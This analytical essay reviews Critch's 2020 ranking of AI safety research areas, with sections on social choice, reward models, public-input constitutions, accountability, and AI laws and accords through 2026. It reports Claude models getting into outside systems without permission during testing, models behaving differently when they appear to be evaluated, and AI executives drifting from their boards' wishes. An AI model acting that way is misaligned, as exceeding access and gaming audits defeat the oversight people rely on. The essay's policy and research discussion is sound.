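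He then questioned the third and fourth steps of the forecast. If society becomes too complicated to follow, he thought one remedy was AI that better represents people's interests in understanding and changing it. That looked to him like single/single alignment, which Critch had scored low. On the fourth step, he could not tell what Critch expected to go wrong once existing institutions had their own AI and were mostly coordinating the activities of other AI systems. If the legal system might not cope, he thought the obvious remedy was to improve it as the demands on it grew.

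Christiano preferred two other kinds of work. One was to improve the relevant institutions directly, in anticipation of AI, which he considered one of the most important things anyone could do to make the world better. The other was to make AI relatively better at the tasks most useful for guiding society, which he ranked among the most important research on AI's effects apart from alignment. He thought neither was much like computational social choice, and that computer scientists were not the best people to do them. He was surprised that he and Critch had reached such different conclusions from such similar starting points.

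Sammy Martin thought it was too early to assume that AI systems would need only the reforms that good government needs anyway. He suggested that studying how learning agents behave in social dilemmas might reveal a damaging way of coordinating that a particular new regulation could prevent. Christiano accepted this and said he was not putting all his hopes on alignment. He was trying to understand why the alternative should matter much more, even before considering how neglected it was.

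Critch replied that making people's agents even more loyal to their users would not help, since giving everyone stronger agents does not make society healthier. Systems have to fit into society, not just serve it, and he thought this required a particular structure as well as a particular objective. He conceded that a very well-aligned system might adopt that structure because its users would benefit, but he did not want to build systems without it and hope they would adopt it.

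This answers Christiano's suggestion about more loyal representatives better than his suggestion about institutions. Critch doubts that courts, regulators and elections, which already force private agents to fit into society, can keep pace. But if speed is the problem, faster courts and better-equipped regulators might solve it, and Christiano recommends that work. Critch's case for social choice is strongest where an institution hands a decision to software, because somebody then has to write down exactly how the software should weigh one person against another.

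### Baum's objection

Critch warned against treating social choice as a complete solution, and referred readers to a critique by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, considers the proposal that AI should act on society's combined ethical views, which appeals to designers who do not want to impose their own. He argues that society has no single combined view. Designers have to make three decisions before they can calculate one:

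- **Standing.** They decide whose views count. Candidates include children, violent criminals, animals, future generations and AI systems, which could outvote everybody by copying themselves.
- **Measurement.** They decide how to find out what those people value. An environmentalist who drives fast gives one answer in a questionnaire and another behind the wheel. Across 41 studies of how much people discount the future, the annual rate ran from −6% to infinity.
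- **Aggregation.** They decide how to combine the results. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it most, so a vocal minority taught it to be obscene.

Somebody has to make these decisions before the process can start, so designers cannot leave them to the process. When American women first won the vote, for example, men made the decision. Baum concludes that people should debate the three decisions, which can matter more than whether an AI system uses social choice at all.

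Baum's objection defeats any claim that social choice is neutral. It is a weaker objection to Critch's position, because he wanted researchers to understand these decisions so that nobody would make them carelessly. But it exposes a gap in the field, since social choice theorists have traditionally concentrated on aggregation, and the decision most relevant to extinction may be about standing. Living voters have their own reasons to prevent a catastrophe next year, but much weaker reasons to prevent the slow exhaustion of something their descendants will need in 300 years. Even a perfect voting rule will not correct that if only the living may vote.

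### Reward models as voting rules

Developers who train a model on many people's judgements are combining those people's preferences, even if they don't mean to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a standard reward model, fitted to pooled comparisons from people who disagree, ranks answers by their Borda count, which rises with the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to another random answer.

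Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students, so training teaches it to mention the grant less. Suppose 80% of users each gain 1 point from the change and the other 20% each lose 10. Users lose 1.2 points on average, but training still favors the change because the comparisons record only which answer people prefer, not by how much. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer, so that developers can see where raters disagree.

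*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what researchers have found since. (This is Daniel Halpern of Google Research, not the Joseph Halpern who studied translucent players.) One problem comes from near-duplicate answers. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A wins. A developer then adds a slightly clumsier version of B, which everybody ranks just below the original. A still beats each version 60% of the time, but B now beats A 40% of the time and its own copy 100% of the time, so B wins with an average of 70% to A's 60%. Language models constantly produce paraphrases, so the result can depend on how many versions of each answer are in the sample. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that have many close neighbors, though somebody must then define "close".

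A stranger result is that a real reward model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second, which no standard voting rule would do. This can happen because the model has to score every answer using the same limited set of parameters.

The survey also covers how much welfare these methods can lose. Let η measure how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. In the worst case, the best possible policy gives people at least about η times as much welfare as the standard method without its usual penalty for moving away from the original model. No method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee that this ratio stays much below η/2. When η is 20, the two ratios are roughly 20 and 10, although the formulas become accurate only as η grows.

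A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lower figure. It looks for a policy whose answers people would prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. For Condorcet's three voters, it would give A, B and C a third of the time each, which at least preserves the disagreement. Asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one could also help, because under mild assumptions it reveals whether an even split comes from indifference or from two camps with strong opposing views.

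These are worst cases and mathematical possibilities, not measurements of any company's model, but they make Critch's table harder to apply. The same piece of work can be both preference learning, which he scored 1, and social choice, which he scored 7. Even if the 1 is for making a product please its customers and the 7 is for deciding how to treat people who disagree, training on pooled feedback does both.

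### Asking the public

Critch expected social choice to become more popular in the 2020s, as pressure grew on technology companies to make decisions on behalf of society. In 2024 Conitzer and colleagues, who included Stuart Russell, could still write that there had not been much work connecting the field to modern alignment. By then a first experiment had already taken place. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained a language model on principles from the public:

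1. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who had all heard of generative AI.
2. The participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Moderators removed duplicates and unusable statements, which left 275.
3. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other.
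4. The researchers turned the highest-scoring statements into a list of principles and trained a model to follow it. They trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's own list.

Multiplying the shares protects a minority that votes as a bloc. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 99% support in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.59 and fail, even though about four-fifths of participants might agree with it. A scattered minority gets less protection, since a statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81 and passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is a reasonable description of how it treats a scattered minority.

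About half the ideas in the public's list were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the two models did about equally well at mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%) and language (72.3% and 72.4%). Huang and colleagues did not directly test whether either model followed its principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. That omits the hardest part of social choice, because people who favour both honesty and kindness can still disagree bitterly about which comes first.

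OpenAI has tried something similar. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the company's rules for its models. OpenAI changed some of the rules where they disagreed. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it invests in this kind of feedback partly to keep humanity in control of how people use AI.

Both experiments give some support to Critch's prediction and to Christiano's view. The first experiment's scoring rule came from research on group decisions, but much of the effort went into finding a representative sample, moderating statements and merging duplicates, problems familiar to pollsters and parliaments. The companies also decided what to ask and what to do with the answers.

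### The connection to extinction

Almost everybody would vote against human extinction, and a simple voting rule would be enough to show that. The failure to respect unanimous preferences is therefore the technical result most relevant to existential safety, although no work cited here has shown that it affects how a real model values human survival.

Social choice is more useful where people agree that they want humanity to survive but disagree about what to give up for it. A person with an incurable disease may accept a 1% risk of catastrophe for faster medical research, while a healthy parent of young children may find that outrageous. Countries that agree to limit AI must also decide how much each will give up. Participants in the public-input experiments gave their views on how models should behave, which is a much easier question than how much risk a company may impose on everyone else.

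Conitzer and colleagues come closer to Critch's main fear. They warn that careless ways of combining people's views could create a basis for conflict between groups, or between the AI systems that represent them. They suggest it might be best to avoid having several systems with competing goals, or at least to design them so that conflict is less likely. In experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, one coordinator for all users usually did better than a separate agent for each, which fits this advice. But the separate agents improved with clearer instructions and roles, not better voting rules.

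The score of 7 for social choice therefore depends mostly on the five-step forecast. Recent work shows that developers make social choices when they train a model and often make them badly, which supports the more modest claim that they should learn the subject. It does not show that better rules would keep an automated economy from harming people. The 6 for fairness has even less direct support, because it relies heavily on a change in researchers' attitudes that none of these studies measured.

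Critch forecast that neglect would fall from 3 in 2020 to 2 in 2030 for fairness, and from 5 to 4 for social choice. The fairness forecast looks about right for statistical methods, where the main conflicts have been clear since 2017 and the remaining choices are political. But Critch considered research on fairness for the sake of society-wide safety "quite neglected", so a 2 is too low for that part of the field. The small drop forecast for social choice is believable. Researchers now know a good deal about how to combine opinions on a chatbot's answers, but they are far from a method that could govern fast-moving companies.

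## Accountability: 8 out of 10

Accountability research aims to make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what machine-learning systems do. Without accountability, even a sound rule for weighing people's interests achieves little, because companies can ignore it without consequence. Critch gave the area 8 for helpfulness, the same as interpretability, but 3 for educational value, the lowest educational score in his table.

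Interpretability helps with accountability because it is hard to assign blame for a decision that nobody can explain. But accountability requires more than an explanation. If a bank's program refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, the applicant also needs to know whether the bank was allowed to use postcodes, who decided to use them, and who can overturn the refusal.

### From opaque models to opaque companies

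Critch makes his case in five steps:

1. Technology companies are black boxes to the rest of society. They can build almost anything in a private laboratory, including things that could do great harm.
2. Society must soon stop allowing this, and treat powerful algorithms as it treats dangerous pathogens in the laboratories of pharmaceutical companies.
3. Machine-learning models are black boxes even to their makers, and some researchers dislike this enough to hold conferences on accountability.
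4. If more researchers work out what accountability means and how to monitor it, employees and regulators may start to ask whether the companies should be more accountable too.
5. If AI services come to do much of the economy's work, automated ways of holding them accountable will make them safer for everyone else.

Critch wrote in 2020 that "virtually no publicly mandated regulations" prohibited a company from deliberately building a misaligned superintelligence, a fake-news generator or a tool for controlling human behaviour, as long as the company kept it in the laboratory. He feared that such algorithms would become far more powerful than society was ready for, and that one might then get out through an accident, malice or poor judgement.

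He contrasted this with pharmaceuticals. On his account, most companies may not knowingly develop synthetic viruses without first showing they can handle them safely. Certified companies must follow standard safety procedures, and outside auditors check that they do. A drug company would not be allowed to proceed just because it promised not to release a virus and to make up its own safety rules, which was much the same promise AI companies were making.

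Private laboratories can do more with viruses than Critch's comparison suggests. American law requires laboratories to register if they hold any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, but federal guidelines on genetic engineering mainly bind institutions that take federal research money. In 2018 Canadian scientists working with a private drug company reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA bought by mail order.

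Algorithms are also harder to inspect. A laboratory usually knows which virus is in its freezer, whereas a developer may not know what a model can do until months after training it. Regulators could instead control what goes into a model. Critch pointed out that controls on data would not be enough, because DeepMind's AlphaZero had reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. He therefore wanted companies to be accountable for their private use of computing power as well, though he declined to say when governments should start restricting it.

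The fourth step is the weakest. Critch had evidence that researchers were losing their "blind faith" in new technology. In 2018 a group of computer scientists had proposed that peer reviewers should consider a paper's possible harms, and by 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, was asking authors to discuss them. But a researcher can object to opaque models and still not want outsiders to read their employer's internal reports. Critch offered this step only "optimistically", and it has as little evidence behind it as his hope that work on robots would make researchers think more about people.

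### Certificates and degrees of blame

One paper on Critch's reading list, by Christoph Dann and three colleagues in 2019, concerns programs that learn by trial and error on real people. A program that is learning to treat patients will sometimes try a poor treatment to see what happens, and doctors cannot tell in advance when it is about to do so. Dann and his colleagues designed algorithms that issue a *policy certificate* before each attempt. The certificate gives two numbers, which hold with high probability:

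- a floor, L, on how well the program's next policy will do on average;
- a ceiling, U, on how well any policy could do.

The next policy therefore falls short of the best possible one by at most U − L. In this invented example, the numbers are cure rates.

| Patients treated so far | Next policy cures at least | Best policy cures at most | Largest possible shortfall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 20% | 95% | 75 points |
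| 1,000 | 52% | 88% | 36 points |
| 10,000 | 71% | 80% | 9 points |

If the usual treatment cures 60% of patients, a hospital could limit the program to supervised trials until its certified minimum cure rate passes 60%. A hospital that used the program without supervision before then would have ignored a written warning, which would make it much easier to say who was at fault. However, the proofs assume that the environment follows fixed rules, and the certificate covers only what the designer chose to measure. A pricing program could certify high profits while cheating customers.

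Other researchers try to define blame itself. Joseph Halpern, whose work on translucent players bears on interpretability, and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a formula in 2018. Suppose that someone takes action a and harm follows. For each alternative a′ that would have made the harm less likely, they calculate

Blame = [P(harm | a) − P(harm | a′)] × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

and take the largest result. N is a number, bigger than any of the costs, that determines how far expense counts as an excuse. Say that a company releases a model untested, with a 10% chance of serious harm, when $1 million of testing would have cut the chance to 2%. If N is $10 million, the company's degree of blame is 0.08 × 0.9, or 0.072. If N is $2 million it is only 0.04. Somebody still has to choose N, and a company and its victims would choose differently.

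By this formula, each of the 1,000 factories that jointly poison a river has a blame of zero. In 2019 Meir Friedenberg and Halpern dealt with this by calculating the blame of every possible group of actors, then dividing each group's blame among its members according to how much each adds to the groups it could join. Identical factories get equal shares. Critch needs this kind of tool for his fifth step, in which he hoped automated accountability would detect and correct pollution or extreme consumption of resources by many AI systems at once. He disagreed with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions but was glad that people were working towards ones that others could accept.

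He gave the area only 3 for educational value because there was so little technical work to learn from, and he hoped the score would not discourage people. The 8 for helpfulness is harder to reconcile with his method. He meant to score areas as they stood, but his five steps describe what accountability would do for the world if people achieved it. Certifying a learning algorithm, for example, does not give outsiders access to a company's laboratory.

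### Filan's objection: unjust demands

Daniel Filan was frustrated that the essay seemed broadly in favour of governance demands, meaning public pressures over AI's effects on society. He expected many demands for accountability to be unjust and to do little for existential safety.

One of his examples was regulatory capture, in which established firms win over their regulator and get rules that are lenient on them and strict on newcomers. Another was regulation by people who know little about an activity and don't care whether its legitimate forms survive. He thought most Americans would say this about either abortion rules in many conservative states or gun rules in many liberal ones.

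Filan also objected to Critch's praise of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. Critch had called it a far from perfect but very good step because it established a bargaining position for humanity, "at least within Europe", over how companies use data. Filan replied that this confused Europeans with the European Union. He argued that a company's board already makes it serve some interests of some people, and that EU regulators make it serve other interests of other people. He wanted to know whether this was an improvement.

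Critch conceded that giving many more people a say is likely to help existential safety, because almost everyone wants humanity to survive and outsiders may judge a company's technology more soberly than its staff do. But he thought the structure of the governance mattered more than the number of people taking part.

Critch answered that he valued the GDPR because with it governments had begun to decide what companies' systems may work out about people, not because it was a typical public demand. He said that once a structure for restricting access to data existed, governments could add limits on its use, such as a ban on using it to deceive or manipulate people. He agreed with Filan that researchers should support only legitimate demands.

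The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some manipulative AI systems, much as Critch hoped, although nobody can show that the ban depended on the GDPR. There is also evidence for Filan's worry about incumbents. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that, a week after GDPR enforcement began, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. The sites tended to keep the big suppliers, including Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising.

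AI companies are now helping to shape their own oversight. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one that July, modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. These companies know more than anyone about testing such models, but they would also gain if the tests suited their own models and delayed a rival's.

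### Holtman's objection: law without research

Koen Holtman liked Critch's principle that technical progress should prepare the way for regulation, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He had worked for a company that made medical equipment, some of it containing AI, and that had to document every step of development and quality control in order to sell it. Regulators could audit the records and keep the product off the market if they thought the process was not good enough. Holtman saw no reason why governments could not, without any new technology, impose the same duties on companies building powerful AI.

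He therefore ranked accountability, interpretability and fairness lower than Critch did. He gave more weight to problems with no low-tech solution, such as *corrigibility*, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Critch's essay does not score corrigibility.

Critch did not reply, and his own comparison to the drug industry supports Holtman. Critch admired that industry's certification, standard procedures and outside audits, none of which came from computer science.

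But medicine gives Critch a partial answer. In 1962, thousands of birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide prompted the United States to require well-controlled studies showing that a new drug works. Congress could require such studies because statisticians and doctors had already developed the randomised trial in the 1940s. An auditor of medical devices likewise has more than documents to rely on, because the profession broadly agrees on what counts as good evidence of safety.

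Some rules need more research than others. Existing methods are enough for a law that makes companies record their tests, report accidents and admit inspectors, but a law that requires a model never to deceive its users is much harder to enforce, because regulators need a way to tell whether the model complies. Critch never answered William_S's request for examples of demands delayed by a lack of research, but some of the rules that governments have written since 2020 may be examples.

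### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no duties specific to general-purpose models. Lawmakers agreed on them only in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

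The documentation is Holtman's paper trail. The testing owes more to earlier technical work, because developers had already shown it was possible, which fits Critch's mechanism. For example, before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had outside experts attack the model and then published some of what they found.

The Act also requires developers to test with methods that reflect the state of the art, so their duties grow as researchers invent better tests, even if the law doesn't change. Critch had imagined research coming first and regulation afterwards, but under this clause researchers can strengthen a rule already in force.

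The threshold is a count of operations, which is a practical test only because researchers had found that a model's abilities rise fairly predictably with the computing power used to train it. They did that research mostly to build better models, and none of it belonged to the area Critch scored.

### California's Senate Bill 53

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he then convened a working group to draw up a framework for regulating the most powerful models. SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching that total would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. The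 heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- summarise their risk assessments, and outside evaluators' part in them, when they release a model;
- send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

All developers of such models must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

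The duty to report on internal use partly addresses Critch's main complaint, since a company can no longer hide a model entirely from the state by not releasing it. But these reports are confidential, and the law does not stop anyone from building a dangerous model. Companies still write their own safety rules, though they now have to publish and obey them.

The revenue threshold addresses half of Filan's objection. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so the law is not a barrier to newcomers. It may still be lenient on incumbents, because it turns their existing practice into the legal standard. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the legislature found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as best practice. This also fits Critch's mechanism, but the companies had mostly demonstrated a way of managing a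 company. Their frameworks do also depend on technical tests for dangerous abilities.

The bill's treatment of audits is the best evidence for Critch's view in this case. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits of developers starting in 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the delay would give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The lawmakers wanted a rule but thought that the people and methods needed to carry it out did not yet exist. The enacted law has no audit requirement.

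SB 53 also leaves out the danger Critch feared most. It defines a catastrophic risk as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a *single incident*. The production web does its harm gradually, so there may never be an incident to report. To cover that, legislators would need a way to measure the combined harm from many systems and divide responsibility for it. Friedenberg and Halpern's method is a start, but using it requires already knowing how each actor's choices affect the outcome. This is a good answer to William_S.

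*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way out of an evidence dilemma, in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. The law makes companies disclose evidence that later policies can use, and similar frameworks have followed in New York and Illinois. On this view, regulation can come before the research and supply some of its data, which fits Holtman's argument better than Critch's. But Ziosi also says that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models to verify what companies tell it.

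### The White House accord

Federal policy has changed direction more than once. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). In June 2026 Trump signed an order on government access to powerful models before release, an arrangement Fortune (2026) describes as voluntary. PPC Land reports that a draft proposed a 90-day review, which the final version cut to 30 days after the industry objected. No discovery about AI explains these reversals. The industry's success in shortening the review is closer to what Filan feared.

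On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
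3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also *aim* to hold the board committee's first review by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

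The accord came after a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) calls the accord a formal version of industry self-regulation. Trump said it was morally binding and that the companies should police themselves. Politics and embarrassment were enough to produce the promise, as Holtman would expect. Technical work also contributed, since the models escaped while developers were testing them. The commenter adamShimi had told Critch that research can also *create* governance demands by finding problems that need rules.

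### Auditors without a standard

Critch wanted outside audits in 2020, and three states have now passed laws on them. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that Illinois now requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. California will convene working groups to write standards for auditors and will bar auditors who aren't registered, and Virginia is studying how to license them.

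Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors do not yet have an agreed method or standard for rigorously auditing a frontier model. The article followed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the same kind of access as the companies' own risk teams have and the right to publish their findings.

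Several of the difficulties are not algorithmic. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards also fear that evaluators with a desk and friends at the company will find it hard to criticise. Anthropic could remove sensitive material from the evaluators' reports, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. Accountants and medical regulators have long dealt with such problems, so Holtman's advice to learn from other high-risk industries applies directly.

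Better contracts would not solve every problem. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who appears to be asking. It kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. The average effects were small, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning does not. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko.

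Unlike a medical scanner, an AI model might behave better when it is being inspected, in which case an audit could follow every procedure and still reach the wrong conclusion. A legal requirement that models behave the same whether or not anyone is testing them would therefore be held up by a lack of research, which is the kind of case William_S asked about.

Holtman was right that governments could begin regulating without waiting for researchers. Most of the duties they have imposed since 2020 are to document, disclose and report, and elections, vetoes and accidents largely determined the timing. Critch's mechanism explains the limits of these rules better than their timing. California's lawmakers planned to delay audits until there were people able to do them, and no government has a reliable way to check a model's most important properties.

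An 8 therefore seems fair for the subject but too high for the papers that made up the field in 2020. Policy certificates and formulas for blame had no visible influence on any of these laws. Tests for dangerous abilities did influence them, but Critch's ten areas did not include such tests. The score is easier to defend if accountability research includes methods for testing and auditing frontier models, which is where a newcomer could now do the most good. Such work also offers far more to learn than it did in 2020, so the 3 for education looks out of date.

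Critch forecast that the area's neglect would fall from 7 in 2020 to 5 in 2030, which implies a little under 6 at the end of 2026. That is plausible if neglect depends only on how much people have learned about auditing. But it also depends on how much progress is needed, which has grown quickly. Six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December. In 2025, California's lawmakers did not expect the profession to be ready for that work until 2030.

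## How others rank the same areas, and why they differ

LessWrong readers liked Critch's essay, though several who praised it did not share its view of the risk. It received 204 points and 37 comments, and is in the site's *Best of LessWrong* collection for 2020. The stories Critch published the following March received 271 points and 64 comments. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, voted +4 for the essay in the site's review of 2020 posts. He wrote that he did not really share Critch's perspective, but was glad to have engaged with it because it dealt with enough of the real problem and differed from the other views he heard. Raemon also voted highly for it, though unsure whether to agree, and hoped that Christiano and Yudkowsky would write something similar, expecting their versions to have "radically different frames".

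### Different estimates of the risks

Shah thought Critch's essay was a good guide for someone who had already chosen to work on technical approaches to future governance, but he was less sure that this was the best choice. He put the chance of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at 10% if people concerned about the long-term future made no special effort. He said the figure was that low mainly because companies already have strong reasons to align their systems. He suggested that Critch might agree about those incentives. In that case, they disagreed mainly about whether ordinary governance would cope with AI, and Shah was much more optimistic that it would.

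Shah's 10% is still more than three times the 3% that Critch treated as the upper limit of tolerable existential risk. If Shah is right, commercial incentives alone leave too much risk by Critch's standard, and researchers who cut that risk by a tenth would lower total existential risk by one percentage point. A helpfulness score of 1 for preference learning makes sense only if incentives work much better than Shah thinks, or if extra researchers can hardly affect the outcome.

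Raemon contrasted Critch's view with one associated with MIRI, while warning that both descriptions were rough guesses and that "MIRI" was shorthand for a way of thinking common on LessWrong. On the MIRI view, the first group to build general AI will gain an overwhelming advantage, and dealing with governments and other institutions is mostly a waste of time because they are stuck in bad patterns. Critch instead expects AI to arrive in many smaller and initially weaker pieces, which become dangerous as they interact with each other and with people. Someone with the MIRI view has little use for voting rules or audits, and needs above all a way to align the one system that will matter.

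The commenter Ofer made a related point, supposing that Critch would rate the single/single areas higher if he came to expect a fast or discontinuous *takeoff*, meaning a sudden leap in what AI can do. Critch did not reply to Ofer, but *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes stories of both fast and slow takeoffs. Critch argued there that competitive pressure and similar processes can get out of control at any speed, because they come from how the parties interact. That is true if several parties speed up together, but it does not address the case in which one of them leaves all the others behind.

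Vanessa Kosoy tried to set out what the choice between the two kinds of work depends on. She distinguished the ability to align one AI system with one user, here called individual alignment, from the ability to align all AI systems taken together with society as a whole, or social alignment. The future then depends on which of them keeps up with AI's growing abilities:

- **Outcome A.** Individual alignment falls behind. Powerful AI serves no one, and the future contains almost nothing that people value.
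- **Outcome B.** Individual alignment keeps up but social alignment does not. A small minority gains absolute power and abuses it, or rival factions go to war.
- **Outcome C.** Both keep up, and AI serves everyone.

Kosoy wanted to know how fast each kind of alignment would progress by default, how hard each was, whether one had to come first, and how bad outcome B would be for people outside the elite. Without detailed arguments on these questions, she was not convinced that social alignment should be the main focus.

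An invented example shows how much the last question matters. Suppose individual alignment has a 30% chance of failing and, if it succeeds, social alignment has a 40% chance of failing. Outcome A is then 30% likely, B 28% and C 42%. Let A be worth 0 and C worth 100. The table shows how much the expected value rises if researchers reduce either chance of failure by one percentage point.

| Value of outcome B | Gain from work on individual alignment | Gain from work on social alignment |
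|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Social alignment is the better choice only if outcome B is worth less than about 9, nearly as bad as losing everything. If social alignment is so neglected that the same effort reduces its chance of failure by two points, it is the better choice as long as outcome B is worth less than about 44. A reader who agrees with Critch about how likely each failure is can therefore still choose the other field if they expect life under an oligarchy to be bearable.

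Christiano doubted that the research areas in Critch's essay would do much about outcome B. He asked why a group that gained far more power than the rest would choose to use methods for sharing it. He suspected that Critch was more worried about futures in which nobody gets what they want. Critch's stories describe such futures, which would give outcome B a value of 0 in the example above.

### Whether aligned companies would let their owners die

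The longest argument about the ranking took place in the comments on the March 2021 stories, in which automated companies trade with each other until the economy no longer sustains people. Christiano asked which decisions in the story an aligned company would make. He agreed that competition pushes companies to produce and invest as efficiently as they can, but said this does not determine who benefits from the proceeds. The machines in the story still get electricity and new factories, so if they served their shareholders, he would expect them to work just as hard to secure food and oxygen for them when those ran short. He also could not see why no AI chief executive would explain to the board where events were leading.

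Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and can wear away. In his account, a company's board at first meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct the AI's course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer. The AI system warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch mentioned antitrust law as one obstacle.

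Christiano thought alignment researchers were trying to prevent exactly this kind of system, one that keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. He thought the scenario was dangerous only to the extent that its AI systems were misaligned.

Both may be right about the same events. Suppose two companies start out equal. The one whose board holds the meetings grows by 10% a year, and the other grows by 20%. After ten years, the second company is about 2.4 times as large as the first. If alignment researchers reduced the burden of supervision enough for the careful company to grow by 19% a year, the other company would be only about 9% larger after ten years. An agreement that made both companies hold the meetings would remove the difference.

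Critch conceded that cheaper alignment would make the boards' choice less tempting. But the largest technology companies were already trying to make their systems do what they wanted, so he thought one more researcher would achieve more by working on the agreement. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment at the time, and that a field cannot grow quickly when companies suddenly need it. He also thought companies might be content with systems that pleased the board and passed audits without being safe. Critch stressed that he was advising the next researcher like Christiano, not asking Christiano himself to change fields.

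Christiano noticed that the story conflicts with Critch's earlier argument that alignment research mostly brings release dates forward. That argument assumes companies wait until a system is reliable, but the companies in the story adopt less reliable systems because those systems are faster. Critch explained that companies wait only until a system is reliable enough to give its owners a competitive advantage, which may be far less reliable than humanity needs. This makes the story consistent with his argument but weakens the case for a score of 1. If companies stop short of what existential safety requires, the market won't supply all the alignment research needed, and other people will have to do the rest. Christiano and Critch did not settle the question of release dates, partly because confidentiality agreements cover much of the evidence about companies' plans.

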